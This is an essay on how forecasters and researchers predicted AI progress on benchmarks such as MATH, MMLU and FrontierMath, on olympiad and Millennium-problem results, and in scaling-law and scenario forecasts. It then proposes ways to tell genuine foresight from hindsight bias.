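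Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics contests, presented without answer choices. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam at levels from high school to graduate study, mostly in subjects other than mathematics. GPT-3 had scored 44% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. MATH looked much harder, with a best score of 6.9%. Its creators observed that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. If that continued, they wrote, substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as bigger models. One person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

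The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The best systems reached 50.3% and 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges, and Planned Obsolescence adds that they had considered anything above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. On the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, the forecasts missed by less than four points. AI did slightly better than predicted at recognizing actions in videos and slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

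Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the crowd, which forecast a score of 52% by June 2025. When he saw that forecast in 2021, he wrote that he was not sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. AI passed 50% within a year.

The evidence about other researchers is weaker because they had not registered any forecasts. Steinhardt thought he expected somewhat faster progress than most of his colleagues, so he suspected they would have done worse than he did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress on MATH, with the real scores far out in the tail of their distributions. But the experts had given no distributions in 2021. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt,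 2023) explains that the expert "forecasts" he had in mind came from informal hallway conversations.

### A single paper at the deadline

The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published its paper on the day the forecasts came due, according to Steinhardt, or one day earlier, according to Planned Obsolescence. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the paper mentioned an unpublished result of around 20%. If Google had published a week later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been somewhat too high, and people might have cited the contest as an example of inflated expectations.

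The Hypermind crowd's forecasts for later years would have been too low even if progress had come slightly later. The crowd expected 21% in June 2023 and 31% in June 2024, both far below what Minerva had already reached. Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the best score by January 1, 2025, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. That score turned out to be 94.8%, while the Hypermind crowd had expected 52% half a year after that date. Barnett's page now shows a community forecast of 95%, but users could revise their forecasts until the question closed.

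The Hypermind forecasters may have been careless, since the prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants. The website also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, which makes a surprising result look more surprising than it should. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later gave a 40% chance that this limit alone explained why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range. For MATH, he was about 90% sure that the result would have landed in the top 5% of his distribution even without the limit.

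Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on how wide the distribution could be. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022. The surprise on MATH was therefore real, though the website may have contributed to the one on MMLU.

One reader argued afterward that the forecasters should have allowed for a big jump, because the best score on an earlier language benchmark had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. This is a good argument that forecasters could have made in 2021, but the reader admitted thinking of it only after seeing the result.

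### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4, at his 66th percentile. Both results were well inside the range he expected. He ranked the Metaculus crowd's forecasts slightly above his own.

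The Hypermind crowd did worse again. Its middle forecast for MMLU was 72.5% in July 2022, which Steinhardt wrote then looked too low because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. GPT-4's score was far outside the crowd's distribution. One participant later wrote that they had stayed out of an MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. A company knew the answer while outsiders were still estimating it, as had happened with AlphaGo's progress before the match with Lee Sedol.

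Two good forecasts could be luck, so Steinhardt also checked his reasons. In 2022 he had listed ways in which MATH scores might improve and roughly how much each could add, for a total of about 14 points. After the result he estimated that GPT-4's size and better training had added 9 points, and that training it to write out solutions step by step had added another 8. He had anticipated most of these sources. But he had forgotten that new models would learn from more data, and that a new system could be worse than the old one in some respect. (The new record-holder had much less mathematical training than Minerva.)

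He also noted that the record depended on OpenAI releasing GPT-4 in time and on someone then training it further on mathematics problems. He did not think it obvious that both would happen, "even with the benefit of hindsight". Few forecasters can make such a claim with authority, because few write down their reasons along with their numbers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger exercise from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI timelines with the institute, the participants stopped revising their forecasts on October 31. ChatGPT came out a month later, so none of them had used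 it.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
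| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single outcome given a 2.3% chance could be bad luck, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to explain that way. If the measures were independent, the probability of all four outcomes would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were not independent, because fast progress in language models would raise all four. It is therefore safer to count the surprises as one large mistake about the speed of progress than as four separate ones.

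The same participants expected too much of climate technology, so general caution does not explain their mistake on AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the experts' advantage on AI did not reflect better forecasting in general. That advantage may also rest on few people, since Hadshar reports answers from only five to nine domain experts on two broader questions about advanced AI.

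In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, and Steinhardt concludes that they had not taken this into account. The experts may have done better simply because they knew about Minerva. By the final stage the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters still gave the score that AI went on to reach less than a 10% chance.

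Argument seems to have changed people's minds less than a published score did. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's view of the long-run threats to humanity. Those threats have no score like Minerva's to check forecasts against, so participants could go on disagreeing.

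### The olympiad gold of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition for the world's best high school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved the same five, just enough for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model had the same two sessions as the students and could not use tools or the internet. The competition's coordinators graded Google's answers.

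In 2022, few people expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a public bet on it with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, put the chance at 16% (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) nevertheless argues that the medals showed little new ability. The five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. A slightly different set of problems could have left both systems without gold, and the forecast of 2.3% would then have looked sensible. But this could have delayed gold by about a year at most, because several AI systems earned a perfect score of 42 at the next olympiad, in July 2026, as *Hurtling through 2026* reports.

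Epoch AI's argument also complicates any defense of the forecasters of 2022. If the medals added little to what AI could already do, then AI had roughly gold-medal ability before the competition, and someone who had followed its progress closely in early 2025 would have had good reason to expect a medal. That person's lack of surprise would be genuine, but it would not be evidence of what people could have expected three years earlier.

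Some forecasts over shorter periods were accurate. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, the best score was 2% until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. Participants in the same survey were too optimistic about a software benchmark, predicting 88% when AI reached 80.9%, and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity benchmark. Their task was much easier than that of Steinhardt's crowd, because they were forecasting one year ahead and the jump to 24% had already shown how quickly such scores could change.

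### Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems

An olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted student can find in an afternoon. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for each in 2000. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of AI forecasters, how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecasts of 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

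In their written reasons, panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Hassabis expected the solution to take a year or a year and a half. Later reports identified the problem as Navier-Stokes, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids. Most panelists with low forecasts either did not mention his remark or gave little weight to statements from companies. Some thought AI could apply known techniques but not come up with the new concepts such a problem would require. One quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

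Other disagreements were about the rules. "Substantially assist" meant that a panel of five specialist mathematicians would consider AI's part original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. "Solved" meant that the Clay institute had accepted the solution, which normally takes at least two years from publication and took more than seven for the Poincaré conjecture.

To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, as Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The panel's 10% for 2027 is hard to interpret because some members were forecasting when AI would find a proof, while others were forecasting when an institute would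 formally recognize one. It would be misleading to quote that figure later as the chance experts gave to AI finding a proof by 2027.

Wording matters just as much in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires an AI system to settle a Millennium problem on its own and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030, but only 17 people had answered.

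Other forecasts were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. A history that included only the forecasts that were too low would make it seem that bolder forecasts were always better.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which have no factors except one and themselves. Primes appear irregularly, but mathematicians can predict how common they are on average, and the hypothesis implies that their actual distribution always stays close to that prediction. Nobody could prove it for more than 150 years.

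On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a broader statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. He developed it with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day the organizations responsible for Lean had announced that the proof passed their checks, and other mathematicians had run it independently.

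Alpöge's letter, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge contributed the plan, which was to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work toward the right full-scale version of that setting. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in part by suggesting a crucial step that he thought would astonish other mathematicians. People still argue over how much credit AI deserves. By this account, the proof would probably meet LEAP's condition of substantial assistance, but not the Metaculus condition that AI operate independently.

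LEAP's question is still open, and the Clay institute is unlikely to accept the proof before late 2028 because of its two-year rule. The fairest comparison is with the panel's forecast for 2030, in which experts gave a 20% chance that AI would have helped solve a problem and the institute would have accepted the solution. The mathematical part was complete about fourteen months after they answered.

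The median Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis itself was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns against treating these medians as what people believed at the time. Metaculus combines each user's latest forecast, and many users do not return to revise theirs, so some of the forecasts behind the November median were months or years old. Mowshowitz guesses that an up-to-date median would have been somewhat earlier than 2035 but still much later than 2026. The drop of at least five years between July and November supports this, since it shows that users who revised their forecasts were choosing earlier dates.

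Alpöge's timeline ends on November 16, four days before the announcement, so in the last few days Metaculus users were unknowingly forecasting a proof that already existed. The timeline begins on October 6 with a related public result from OpenAI. In hindsight, that result could look like an obvious warning, but it was described as the first step toward a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only in an account by someone who already knew the outcome.

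Claude's own forecast was also far too low. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude gave a 0.05% chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within a 40-day window, and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median implied a 50% chance by 2035, which comes to about 0.6% for every 40 days if spread evenly over the nine years. Even the highest probability Claude considered reasonable was below that, although Claude's question was about one particular effort and the Metaculus median covers a proof by anyone. Mowshowitz thinks the biggest mistake was failing to ask why someone would pose such a specific question, since one likely reason was that the proof had already been found.

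The Riemann proof surprised traders in a prediction market on P versus NP, another Millennium problem. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the market's probability that someone would settle this question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Traders who had expected the proof would have had little reason to move the price so far. Mowshowitz considers the rise an overreaction, but also thinks that 5% had been too low.

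The table below lists the main forecasts in order. For forecasts given as probabilities, the last column gives the chance assigned to what happened.

| Forecast | Date made | Outcome | Size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | August 2021 | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Hypermind: 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022 | August 2021 | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Hypermind: 52% on MATH by June 2025 | August 2021 | 94.8% by January 2025 | At least 42.8 points too low |
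| Steinhardt: distribution for MATH in June 2023 | July 2022 | 69.6% | Small: result at the 41st percentile |
| Steinhardt: distribution for MMLU in June 2023 | July 2022 | 86.4% | Small: result at the 66th percentile |
| Hypermind: 72.5% on MMLU by June 2023 | July 2022 | 86.4% | 13.9 points too low |
| Tournament superforecasters: olympiad gold by July 2025 | By October 2022 | Gold in July 2025 | Gave it 2.3% |
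| Tournament domain experts: olympiad gold by July 2025 | By October 2022 | Gold in July 2025 | Gave it 8.6% |
| Survey median: 40% on FrontierMath in 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| McLau: 60% that an o-series model solves a Millennium problem in 2025 | Before the end of 2025 | None did | Gave the actual outcome 40% |
| LEAP experts: 20% that AI helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | August–September 2025 | Riemann proof in November 2026, not yet eligible for the prize | Cannot be scored yet |
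| Metaculus: Riemann proof in the 2040s | July 2026 | November 2026 | At least 13 years too late |
| Metaculus: Riemann proof in about 2035 | Just before November 20, 2026 | November 2026 | About 9 years too late, partly from old entries |
| Claude: success of an effort like Alpöge's within 40 days | Around the time of the proof | The effort succeeded | Gave it 0.05% |

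## How to tell hindsight bias from real foresight

Most of these forecasts were too low, but a few people expected language models to improve quickly, and some of them said so in writing. When one of them now says "I saw this coming", the memory may be accurate. We can't determine whether it is from the average bias found in experiments.

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, researchers at OpenAI published evidence that larger language models would keep getting better. The people GPT-3 surprised may not have been following the research. If so, their surprise is poor evidence that the advance was hard to predict. Whether this objection holds depends on what the early texts predicted.

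### What the scaling laws predicted

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each. Loss is a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It fell along a smooth curve as the researchers increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing power. When text and computing power were plentiful, the curve for parameters was

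loss = (c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, a cut of about 5%. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so the formula implies a loss about 30% lower.

The general prediction held up. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern observed that GPT-3 had continued the forecast trend with no sign of flattening. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks become more intelligent just by being trained at a much larger scale, and Gwern was among its strongest defenders.

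Yet GPT-3 surprised Gwern too. Gwern knew the scaling papers but had thought the results of other large models showed that the curves were starting to bend, and that going past 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Gwern answered "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did. Gwern's surprise is evidence against the view that only inattentive people were surprised.

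Gwern's own forecasts were mixed. In the 2020 essay, Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, but *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022) lists the companies that had since built models like it. Gwern also predicted there that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and Gwern has since marked that prediction as the most important wrong one on the page. On the same page, Gwern suggested mathematics as a possible source of the next big surprise, which was a good guess.

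### Why a predictable loss does not predict abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and it is hard to translate into abilities. Gwern extended the curve relating loss to computing power to a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power as GPT-3, and got a loss of about 1.24, down from 1.73. But Gwern did not know what such a model would be able to do, and did not know of anyone who did.

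Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) focused on this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Five of them had also worked on the 2020 scaling paper, so they had no reason to play down how well the scaling curves worked. Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have seen almost no progress to extrapolate.

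Forecasting AI progress has been compared with forecasting the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes one popular explanation of how overall progress can be smooth even when individual skills appear suddenly. In this explanation, a model has to learn many separate skills, some of which matter for far more text than others. Each skill may appear suddenly, but if their importance follows a power law, the total loss still falls smoothly. A forecaster who knows only the total loss cannot tell which skill will come next.

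Researchers came to call such sudden gains "emergent abilities", and in 2023 critics argued that some of them came from how the tests were scored. A sum counts as wrong if even one digit is wrong. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. Under that assumption, GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right, which looks much more like steady improvement.

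If the critics are right, a forecaster who had measured accuracy digit by digit could have seen the ability coming. That would make some advances more foreseeable in principle, but it is not evidence that anyone foresaw them. Finding the measure that gives a smooth curve is also much easier after the ability has appeared. Ganguli and colleagues point out that nobody may know a model can do something until a user happens to try it, so some abilities had no curve.

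A researcher who said in early 2020 that loss would keep falling showed real foresight about loss. If the same researcher now claims to have known that language models would write software, that claim needs separate evidence.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

The best example of foresight about AI abilities may be *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a story that describes year by year how AI might develop. It was written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In the story, companies turn large models into chatbots in 2022, and hype reaches "insane" levels in 2023. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

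These predictions were all close to what happened. Collier (2026) called them "frighteningly accurate" in an interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo explained that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

He also got a good deal wrong. He expected the shortage of computer chips to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He thought AI would learn to act on its own partly by playing games such as Diplomacy, but companies mostly trained it on coding, mathematics and web research. His largest error was predicting that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate territories by 2026, each with its own software. He also slightly underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

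*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions that the scenario made for 2022 to 2024. The grader judged 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share judged completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The overall record is impressive for a story whose author expected reality to diverge from it quickly, but the grader spent only about an hour on the evaluation and relied mostly on intuition.

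The grades also depend on who gives them. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 nobody would train anything "substantially bigger". The grader counted this among his most impressive predictions. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Both readings are reasonable, since he never defined "substantially".

A reader, Thane (2025), asked Kokotajlo whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found his scenario a boring default. Kokotajlo recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it seemed about right. If he remembers correctly, a small group of insiders shared his expectations and may be right to say "we expected this." The field as a whole can't say the same, because in the summer of 2022 hundreds of researchers predicted much later dates for many language abilities.

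### Right about the trend, wrong about the date

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra tried to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, would arrive. She estimated how much computing power AGI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when developers would have it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the importance of scale and the boom in data centers. But her central estimate for AGI was in the 2050s, and most forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

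Most of the gap comes from Cotra's assumption that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to expect the effective computing power for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on the efficiency assumption than on any other main part of the model.

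People generally agree that AGI has not arrived, so they are judging Cotra's date against newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. The report still shows how selective memory can be. Someone who agreed with Cotra in 2020 could now truthfully recall either expecting the AI boom or thinking that AGI was more than thirty years away, and hindsight makes the first memory more likely to come up.

Some of the boldest early forecasts survive mainly as recollections. Kokotajlo told Collier that in the 2000s Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was already predicting AGI for the late 2020s. This is one person's memory of what another said about twenty years earlier. Legg's own words from the time would be much better evidence, though nobody could judge the prediction until the decade is over.

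### One-year forecasts and simple trends

Forecasters do better over shorter periods. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the one-year survey for 2025 that came so close on FrontierMath. The 421 participants could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did. Epoch AI's review covers the other measures too.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
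|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
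| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the FrontierMath result is less impressive because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI's o3 model made its big jump on FrontierMath while the survey was open. The median of forecasts made before the jump was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% above it.

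On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Many participants had not extended the existing trend, and some thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high. Participants had given reasons for their optimism, such as the effort companies put into this benchmark. Epoch AI's reviewer found these reasons broadly right and was puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%. If it had, people would now use the same reasons to explain why everyone should have expected it.

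Judgment may add less to a forecast than people think. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in the 2022 tournament with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the combined forecast still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

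These questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate technology, so the result does not show that a trend line would have predicted AI progress. But M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, found similar evidence in electronics. When they tried to predict advances in 204 measures of electronic components, adding data on products and competition to a measure's past record did not improve the predictions. However, in the 29 measures they studied most closely, about 78% of the periods of large improvement lasted only one year. When progress comes in bursts like this, a trend line can be accurate over a decade but still be wrong about a particular year.

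Some successful forecasts can fairly be described as "You only had to extend the trend", but that description leaves out the choice of trend. In 2021 a forecaster could have extended the falling loss of language models or their very slow gains on competition mathematics, and would have reached quite different predictions depending on which they chose.

### A four-part test for claims of foresight

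A claim to have foreseen an advance deserves belief to the extent that the forecast meets four conditions.

1. It has a date. The record must come from before the outcome, and the claimant must not have been able to change it unnoticed. Gwern's essays carry later notes, some of them marked with a year, so anyone scoring them has to separate the original text from the additions.
2. It is specific. Two people who disagree about AI should be able to agree on whether the forecast came true. "The hype is building", another line from Kokotajlo's scenario, does not meet this condition.
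3. It carries a probability. Someone who wrote in 2019 that language models might learn to program could have meant 5% or 80%, and will probably remember the higher figure.
4. It comes with the claimant's other forecasts. A correct prediction means little if the same person made twenty others that failed.

The last condition matters because people usually look for successful forecasters after the event. Suppose that 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future of AI by tossing a coin. There is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. An interviewer who finds that person will hear a convincing account of how they did it, and nobody will interview the others. But if that person answers ten more questions the same way, they will get about five right on average.

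Kokotajlo is very unlikely to have been guessing at random, since he described several changes in the technology in the right order and at roughly the right time. But he became famous as a forecaster partly because his scenario turned out well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right" before listing exceptions, and its author helped to write AI 2027, Kokotajlo's next scenario. A fair assessment would also grade other scenarios from 2021. Kokotajlo invited a similar comparison when he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario that they had written that year.

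Kokotajlo's later forecasts are a better check, because readers saw them before the results came in. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by his own team, estimates that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace that *AI 2027* predicted. The grader of his 2021 scenario thought it was too cautious about what AI would be able to do. He has therefore erred in both directions, as good forecasters normally do, and did not know in advance what would happen.

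One claim that passes the test is that participants in the AI Digest survey foresaw how far AI would get on RE-Bench in 2025. They made their forecasts in advance, and the benchmark already had a scoring rule that set the starting code at 0 and human expert level at 1. The result fell within 86.6% of the 149 usable 80% ranges. Epoch AI published the group's failures alongside its successes. The claim covers only one year and a group with a strong interest in AI, and the final score is based on five of the benchmark's seven problems.

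The comments on *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* include a claim of foresight that cannot be checked. The post's author regretted not foreseeing that companies would connect fairly general AI systems to the internet and release them widely, but wondered whether this seemed foreseeable only because of "hindsight bias". A commenter replied with a "distinct memory" of having written that commercial pressure would make release inevitable, so arguments about whether an AI could escape confinement were beside the point. But the commenter could not remember which of three websites it was on, and none had a good way to search old comments. The remembered forecast therefore has no date, exact wording or probability, and nobody can compare it with the commenter's other forecasts from the time.

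The memory may still be accurate. The same commenter cited publications from 2015 and 2018 that discussed the financial incentives to deploy increasingly capable AI, which meet the first condition and part of the second. A claim that fails the test is unproven, and true memories often fail it, as false ones do.

### The study that nobody has published

No published study appears to have measured hindsight bias about AI advances by comparing recorded forecasts with recalled ones. The closest thing to an eyewitness report is Gwern's remark in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that, within half a year of GPT-3, researchers were rushing to explain "how they had predicted it all along". This is one observer's impression, and Gwern does not compare any researcher's claim with that researcher's earlier statements, so some of them may really have predicted it. The case that hindsight bias shapes how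 people remember AI progress therefore rests on experiments on other topics and on the gap between old forecasts and present attitudes.

The missing study would not be hard to run. Researchers could return to people whose forecasts are already on file, such as the participants in the 2022 tournament or the AI Digest survey, and ask them without warning to recall their numbers. For each person, they could then calculate

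shift = (recalled forecast − original forecast) / (outcome − original forecast).

If someone predicted 62% on Cybench, the result was 82%, and they now remember predicting 70%, their memory has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the result, a shift of 0.4. The shift is 0 if they remember their forecast accurately and 1 if they remember predicting 82%.

The questionnaire would need control questions that still have no answer, as well as questions about advances that failed to arrive on time. Participants who revised their forecasts would be a problem, because they might correctly remember the later version. The researchers would have to ask participants for their original number as well as how predictable the advance now seems, since *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that the two measures can move in opposite directions.

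Existing projects come close to separating hindsight bias from foresight. *Forecasting AI Progress* recommends following larger groups of AI researchers for more than three years to see how individuals change their forecasts. Asking them to recall their earlier forecasts would add almost no work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were given earlier evidence about 100 AI-related advances and told to skip any they recognized. They answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the language model GPT-4o.

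This suggests that the earlier evidence contained useful clues, so some advances were partly foreseeable. But the participants already knew how fast AI had progressed overall, which people at the time did not, and nobody asked them to recall a forecast. If the researchers told half the participants the outcomes and asked them to answer as though they did not know, they would be repeating Fischhoff's second experiment with AI advances instead of the British-Gurkha war.

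## How explaining a language model makes its abilities look obvious

Until someone runs that study, experiments on other topics are the best guide to how a surprising AI advance might come to look obvious. They suggest that much of the change happens when people explain a result, rather than when they just learn about it.

### From outcome to explanation

Suppose a language model passes a bar exam. Someone who hears the news soon explains it by noting that developers trained the model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, including law books and court opinions. That is true, but it brings to mind only the facts that favored success. A year earlier, the same person could have given good reasons to expect failure. The gains from larger models might have leveled off, or the model might have written fluent answers that misapplied the law. Nobody needs these possibilities to explain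 a pass, so the person stops considering them. The pass is then easy to explain, and the person mistakenly concludes that it was also easy to predict.

People rarely notice themselves doing this. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff (1976) proposed that people immediately fit a new fact into everything else they know about the subject and cannot easily undo this. In one experiment, he showed people general-knowledge questions with the correct answers marked, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and asked them to respond as they would have without the answers. On 19 of 25 questions, they gave the correct answer a higher probability than people who had not seen it. Even when nobody had known an answer, people did not admit that they would never have guessed it.

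Roese and Vohs draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes to explain why people overlook alternatives in hindsight. People looking ahead can accept that many causes might lead to many outcomes, but when they look back, they start from a single outcome and tend to trace it to one or a few causes. They often stop at the first plausible cause, as an observer of the Concorde crash in 2000 might have settled on pilot error before investigators found that a piece of metal on the runway was to blame. The first cause that comes to mind for a language model's abilities is usually next-word prediction, but those abilities also depended on the design of the network, the amount of text and computing power, and later training in following instructions. Nobody had shown beforehand that this combination would be enough to produce them.

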